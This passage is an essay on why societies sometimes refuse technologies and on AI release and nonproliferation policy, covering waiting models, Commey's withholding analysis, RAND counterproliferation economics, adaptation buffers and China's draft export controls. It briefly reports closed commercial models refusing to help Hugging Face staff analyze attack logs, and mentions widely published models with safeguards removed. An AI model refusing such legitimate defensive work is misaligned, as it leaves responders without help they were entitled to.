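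- geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century
- nuclear power, which some countries have limited at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year
- challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers, and which might have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic

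These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are large enough to make the restraint surprising. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well, so they have good reason to be cautious.

Refusal can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition began to slow construction around 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to cut costs, and the high costs discouraged further construction. This is something like a ratchet working against a technology. The taboo on geoengineering research was more fragile. It broke after the editor of a major climate journal defied it, and the number of papers increased more than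 twentyfold within two years.

These cases are weaker evidence of resistance if the people who refused a technology had little to gain from it. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, including people who pay nothing for it. A drug company that finished its COVID-19 vaccine a month earlier might have saved many lives without selling many more doses. AI Impacts doesn't know whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance.

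### Cloning, blinding lasers and chemical weapons

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. They have since cloned monkeys, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. The knowledge is public and some laboratories could probably make the attempt, so countries have restrained only the use of that knowledge. There is no binding worldwide ban. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back without explicitly coordinating, because she thinks cloning or genetically altering people would make a country more competitive.

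Human cloning might give a country an advantage, but not soon. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least twenty years for the clones to grow up, and they might choose other careers. Cloning also offers little to most prospective parents, and it is risky, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Countries have therefore given up a modest benefit that would have taken decades to arrive.

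Governments adopted a treaty against blinding lasers in 1995, when the weapons were close to mass production. Goldblat explains in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that the treaty prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not outlaw making them. It also allows lasers that blind people incidentally, such as lasers aimed at optical equipment. According to FAS, it has no verification provisions and does not prevent development or stockpiling. The treaty therefore restricts use and some access, but not knowledge.

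The expected spread of blinding lasers was one of the arguments for banning them. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts that experts had called proliferation "inevitable" if governments allowed development, and that the Red Cross expected such a weapon to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Rich countries would have had the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade their armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them.

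Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, believes that no one has ever produced or used blinding laser weapons. That may be slightly overstated, because a Chinese company reportedly made a small number of them. Still, the predicted proliferation did not happen. The armed forces gave up little, since Goldblat considers the weapon's military value limited and they could keep their other lasers.

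Chemical weapons are the best example of access withdrawn after a capability had spread. The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile (OPCW, 2023). It has supervised the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tons since 1997 (OPCW, 2023).

The word "declared" matters because Syria's previous government did not declare all of its chemical weapons. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) describes a continuing effort to destroy the undeclared weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria's authorities have destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work there since 2014. Chemists also still know how to make chemical weapons.

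The strongest armies had the least to lose by giving up gas. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that gas is a poor weapon for them because they rely on moving fast, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. Gas is also cheap to defend against. A mask and protective suit cost roughly $500 per soldier, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. The main powers stockpiled gas in the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield, although they showed little restraint in other ways.

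Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion probably mattered more than Devereaux allows. But his account explains why the heaviest users since then, Iraq in the 1980s and Syria in its civil war, had weaker armies. Cross (2017) argues in *Long Ignored* that chemical and biological agents have been significantly useful against insurgents. If so, some of the governments that gave them up lost a useful weapon.

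### The dispute over inevitability

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. People may neglect one route to a capability for a long time, but general progress in instruments and understanding should eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds, or open another.

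The conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might keep doing science and never develop a technology within their reach. But the conjecture has no deadline, so thirty years without a cloned baby is hardly evidence against it. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone will use a capability once they have it.

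The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, make a more immediate version of this argument. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. It accepts that people can refuse a technology if something else does nearly the same job, as they can refuse nuclear power because they have coal and gas. But it argues that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if the technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can match.

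Inventors often make the same discovery independently, as happened when researchers outside GCHQ rediscovered its secret encryption method. Two people found the modern method of smelting aluminum in 1886, one in France and the other in the United States. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies, even though their populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

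Simultaneous discoveries are also a biased sample because they show what happens when several people are looking for the same thing. Nobody investigated penicillin properly until 11 years after its discovery. According to Maas, weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, in 1733.

Other critics worry more about the effects of believing in inevitability. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) observes that AI companies profit when people think their products are unavoidable. The Mechanize essay, for example, ends with a job advertisement. Eisikovits also notes that smartphones seemed inevitable until American school districts began banning them. Those bans apply only in schools, but they reversed a habit that many people had considered permanent.

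Such claims may also influence lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often described AI development as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal came to a similar view and argued that a pause was unfeasible. The paper suggests that this belief makes legislators' jobs easier, because they don't have to write a difficult law against something they think nobody can stop. This doesn't show that the witnesses were wrong, but believing that AI development is inevitable can help make it so.

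Much of the dispute is about time. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, finds that people who disagree about AI's future often differ less over the technology than over how technological change works and what period they have in mind. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, but see little value in it. Bostrom also expects most technologies to arrive eventually, but thinks their order matters a great deal, because a defense is far more useful if it comes before the weapon. Grace suspects that people often treat a temporary delay as worthless.

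The other main disagreement is about which technologies people can refuse. Cloning, blinding lasers and chemical weapons are weak evidence against Mechanize's rule, because none offered its leading opponents a quick and overwhelming advantage. Geoengineering is a better test because it might return about a thousand times its cost, although the benefits would be spread over many countries and mostly decades away. The rule is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can answer any example of refusal by saying the advantage was too small or too slow.

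Nuclear weapons offer some support to both sides. They give their owners an advantage that nothing else matches, and nine states have them, so refusal has not been universal. But Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Even if that count includes all nine current nuclear states, more than 70% of the programs ended with the state having no bomb, including South Africa's. Some of the other states that ended up without one had American protection as a substitute.

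Restraint by most states would achieve much less if nuclear weapons could be copied like computer files. AI model weights can be, so if nine developers each had a dangerous model and one published its weights, the other eight could do little by withholding theirs.

Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Governments could more easily abandon a project if it needed many years before producing anything profitable, or if a single institution controlled it. AI earns money at each stage of its development, and many companies are working on it. Mirror life is a more promising candidate for lasting restraint because nobody can make it yet and few people need it.

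## How to decide on a release that cannot be undone

A developer may expect a dangerous capability to spread eventually, but it still has to decide whether to release it now. It can withhold a model for a year and then publish it, but it can't take back a model it has published. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why this matters in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of natural areas that nobody could restore after development. If people may later learn more about what such an area is worth, developing it now takes away their chance to act on what they learn. That loss counts against developing it now, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome and doesn't mind risk.

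### The value of waiting

Suppose a release yields 10 units of benefit if it is benign and does 30 units of harm if it is not, and that there is a 20% chance of harm. Releasing it now is worth, on average:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Now suppose the developer can wait until it knows the truth, at the cost of one unit of benefit. It will then release only if the release is benign, so waiting is worth:

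0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

Delaying the release loses 0.8 on average and avoids 6 in expected harm. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 3%.

The advantage of waiting depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a harmful release after only 2 units of harm, releasing immediately would be worth 7.6, slightly more than waiting. This supports offering a model as a closed service first, since users get much of the benefit and the developer can still switch the model off if it discovers a danger.

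Above all, the calculation assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 1.2, because the developer takes the same risk for a smaller benefit. But even imperfect tests can justify a delay. Suppose they catch a harmful release with probability *d* and never raise false alarms. Waiting is then worth 1.2 + 6*d*, which beats releasing now if the tests catch more than about 13% of harmful releases. False alarms would raise that threshold. Some dangers are also hard to find before release, because they appear only when many people use the model.

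A rival may release the same thing in the meantime. If it does so with probability *q*, whether or not the release is harmful, the developer's restraint prevents harm only when the rival also holds back:

value of waiting = 7.2 − 6*q*

This is more than 2 as long as *q* is below about 0.87, so "someone else will do it anyway" is a weaker argument than it sounds. Even if a rival has a 50% chance of releasing, waiting is worth 4.2, about twice as much as releasing now. But *q* rises with the number of rivals. If each has an independent 20% chance of releasing, ten rivals make *q* 0.89, and waiting is then worth less than releasing now.

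The threshold also applies only if the developer counts everyone's benefits and harms, and if a rival's release doesn't reduce the benefit of the developer's own. If a company would lose half its remaining benefit when a rival published first, the threshold would fall from 0.87 to 0.54. A company that ignored harm to other people would never wait.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Attackers might also get the capability during a delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups need to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, might steal the weights, distill the model through a hosted service or buy access through a reseller. Many defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, lack those options. Withholding the model could therefore delay defenders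 more than the attackers the delay is meant to stop.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. If the yearly rate is λ, the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and the probability of still having no substitute after *t* years is:

*e*^(−λ*t*)

The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would therefore raise the chance of having the capability by then by 39 percentage points for an adversary and 50 for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, defenders gain more from the release.

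When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a capability generally gives adversaries more time with it than defenders get. But this doesn't settle whether to release. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, would probably find no substitute, so they would gain nearly the full capability from a release. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, release has still benefited adversaries slightly more than defenders.

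Commey also shows that, other things equal, the case for release gets stronger as adversaries get faster. In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold speed above which release becomes better than controlled access. The threshold is lower when defenders protect one another more effectively, for example because maintainers in different countries look after different software. If casual misuse or permanent losses are severe enough, controlled access is better however fast the adversaries are.

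A developer can also give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. This helps only if the defenders finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a yearly rate μ, the chance of success in a window of *t* years is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)*t*))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy. A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time, but the two weeks that Z.ai gave its partners before publishing GLM 5.3 would succeed only about 9% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year window would have an 11% chance, and making it longer would hardly help.

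To compare whole policies, Commey calculated the total welfare from each under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe casual misuse and slow adversaries | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | Fairly high misuse, but broad access is valuable for defense | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate misuse and productive defenders | 43.6% |
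| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of the combinations when the ranges are narrower and 32.3% when they are wider. It also does much better if the benefits of openness are small. Nobody has measured the main inputs, including how long adversaries take to find substitutes.

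The success of open weights with safeguards also depends on a doubtful assumption. Commey accepts that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards but assumes, in the baseline, that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse by casual users. That seems high, because people have already published thousands of models with the safeguards removed, and a casual user can download one. If the safeguards deterred almost nobody, this policy would be much like releasing with minimal restrictions, which wins least often.

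The model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, although attackers and defenders often get one on the same day, when somebody publishes a new open-weight model. The advantage then depends on who can use it sooner. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized chips, which a state agency could obtain much more easily than a small hospital. In an extension of the model that includes the time each group needs to start using the weights, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders can use them sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

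Restrictions can also delay defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed commercial models refused to help its staff analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They refused because the records contained real attack commands. This is only one incident, and publishing weights is not the only remedy. Commey suggests that companies could give identified emergency responders special access to closed models, or that responders could keep their own vetted model without publishing it.

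Unlike Arrow and Fisher, Commey leaves out learning. The developer chooses a policy at the start and never discovers partway through that its model is more dangerous than it thought. The results may therefore understate the value of withholding a model if the developer would use the delay to run informative tests.

### How falling costs wear down controls

Commey assumes that each group's speed is fixed, but substitutes get easier to find as the cost of a given capability falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models how falling costs affect governments' efforts to keep dangerous AI away from people they don't trust. Each potential user compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth having. The gap between the number who want it and the number the authorities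 will tolerate then grows, so controls can become less effective even if nobody relaxes them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten organizations would pay at least $100 million for a dangerous capability, 100 would pay at least $10 million and 1,000 would pay at least $1 million. If the cost starts at $100 million and falls threefold a year, the number of willing buyers triples every year. Authorities who can afford to watch 200 organizations would be overwhelmed after about 2.7 years. Export controls that doubled the cost would delay this by less than eight months.

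Better enforcement methods might provide more time. If the cost of monitoring buyers grew only with the square root of their number, the same budget would last about 5.5 years. Such methods might include checks at a few large cloud companies that together serve thousands of customers, although a buyer with its own chips could avoid those checks.

In Sytsma's framework, control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The recommended policies therefore aim to make the capability more expensive to acquire and to keep enforcement from becoming much more expensive as the number of potential users grows.

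Sytsma thinks governments should use the time to build defenses and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. To make a virus, an attacker might need synthetic DNA, which suppliers can screen even after the AI models are widely available. Hacking is harder to control this way, because an attacker may need only a computer and a vulnerable target.

### Nonproliferation

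Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep catastrophically dangerous AI away from terrorists, as governments do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI services, including customer identity checks, filters on a model's answers and mandatory testing. The three expect rival great powers to cooperate on this, as they did over nuclear weapons, because terrorists with such tools would threaten them all.

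Their case is strongest where a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, because reducing the number of people who could carry one out is valuable even if controls don't stop everyone. In addition to controls, they want tougher infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, agrees that misuse is a danger but disagrees that nonproliferation is the remedy. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of capability. Frontier models need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with an attack, and that level of capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities have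 to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She thinks chip controls might limit how many developers can train frontier models but can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that American chip controls have failed by their own standard, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. They add that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. In their view, the controls encouraged Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June 2026 gave foreign customers another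 reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenRouter's traffic is a poor measure of which models are most capable, because its users often choose models for their price. The gap might also have narrowed faster without the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the chip restrictions have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but even effective ones can't stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained.

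### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes that governments treat the time before a dangerous capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can see that the capability is coming and ends when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments should prepare for a world in which attackers have it.

For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, using the best new models in defensive software before attackers can get comparable ones, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak detection, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

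The buffer gets longer if people recognize a danger earlier or if the capability spreads later. Toner therefore supports limited delays, including the usual practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first. Forecasting can make the buffer longer than the measured capability lag, because a warning may come before even the closed model exists. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help them.

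*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks harmless uses. Society can still intervene later by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage. If a gang plans a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, police might arrest its members before they attack, a patched network might keep them out, and backups might let the hospital reopen quickly if they get in. A government can work on all three measures even if it has no influence over the model the gang uses.

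Toner admits that her plan may still fail if AI improves so fast that several threats arrive together, or if the defenses take too long to build. She also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's extra post-training for GLM 5.3 was such an improvement. Much of the buffer against anyone who could have done the same to the public GLM-5.2 was gone before the new model came out.

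Toner's disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is sometimes smaller than it appears. She finds that many of them, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to prepare. But she reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that its developers couldn't control.

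### Resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defenses. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Toner wants to prepare for particular capabilities as they approach, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on protections that help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

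Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that automatically finds flaws in other programs. Tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, have long searched on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders used them too, often with better access to the code, and software became safer. They think this shows that a society can cope with a superhuman hacking tool without restricting it, though they acknowledge that early internet attacks did serious damage before defenses improved.

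The comparison has limits. A fuzzer finds ways to crash a program but, unlike Mythos Preview, doesn't turn a crash into a working attack. Repairing flaws is also now slower than finding them. Maintainers were slow to repair the flaws that Anthropic reported, so better search tools may mostly lengthen defenders' list of repairs.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to what strict control would require. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, probably restrict access to closed ones, and extend its powers with each new technology. The burden would fall on companies and ordinary users, not on the people who commit the attacks. They don't reject every restriction, though. They consider chip controls a modest measure and think limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

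They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and action by schools, hospitals and power companies that may never have thought about AI. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, and the president can sometimes do it alone. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because if a government can't organize a broad defense within the next few years, a narrow restriction may be the only protection it provides.

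### What evidence would favor each strategy

The case for nonproliferation would be stronger if controls measurably lengthened the time open models take to match closed ones. So far that lag is a matter of months and shows no clear trend. Researchers could compare it before and after a major change in chip rules, though they would have to allow for other causes. It would also help to know whether people other than the developers can run the most dangerous models. If these models kept needing dozens of specialized chips, chip controls would stay useful for longer.

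The case for adaptation buffers depends on whether defenders can finish their work within those months. The relevant measure is how long it takes to install protection after defenders receive access, not how many flaws they find. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. The announcement included no figures on repair times. If the clearinghouse published them, people could compare them directly with the lag.

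The case for resilience would be stronger if well-defended organizations suffered little extra harm after a capability became public. The publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 is a natural test of this. Spending on defense is probably worthwhile if losses rise at companies with poor security but not at similar companies with good security. If losses rise at both, the defenses are not good enough.

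The answer may differ from one danger to another. Software owners can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a successful attack on one company leaves most others unharmed, which favors adaptation and resilience against most hacking. An engineered virus could spread from a single release before anyone had a vaccine, so even an imperfect control might be justified. For mirror bacteria, preventing their creation is the only strategy with much promise.

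### China's draft export controls

Governments can choose different strategies for different models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover some advanced AI but exempt whatever is already public. The draft lists 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of AI that generates and modifies malicious code by itself, and require a license for AI that helps people find software flaws.

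In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the export controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. With this exemption, the ministry in effect concedes that such releases cannot be reversed, since a ban on exporting weights that anyone abroad can already download would achieve almost nothing. The ministry gave a different reason, that it wanted to encourage international exchange, and Chinese companies also benefit when foreigners build on their models.

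The exemption makes a large practical difference. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that a model's core technology would need a license if the model met any one of three tests: at least 10^26 calculations, at least two trillion weights, or a place among the ten best models in the world. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but both would be exempt because their developers have published them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit, but it is closed, so it would not be exempt.

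The top-ten test moves with the frontier, so a model controlled one year may not be controlled the next. The spokesperson also said the ministries would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated. In Toner's terms, the rule mostly applies to the frontier rather than holding back a fixed level of capability forever.

The draft would let foreigners keep using even restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, AsiaOne reports. Installing such a model abroad would count as an export because the technology itself would leave China. This matches the difference between closed models, which people use through online services, and open models, which they can download and run themselves.

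Public comment on the proposals closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including licenses that let foreigners use them, so officials can learn about a transfer while they can still influence it. But the ministry plans automatic licenses for open-source releases of AI technology, and it expects to issue them almost as soon as a company applies. A developer could therefore publish a restricted model with little delay, and once the model was public, the exemption would presumably cover it too.
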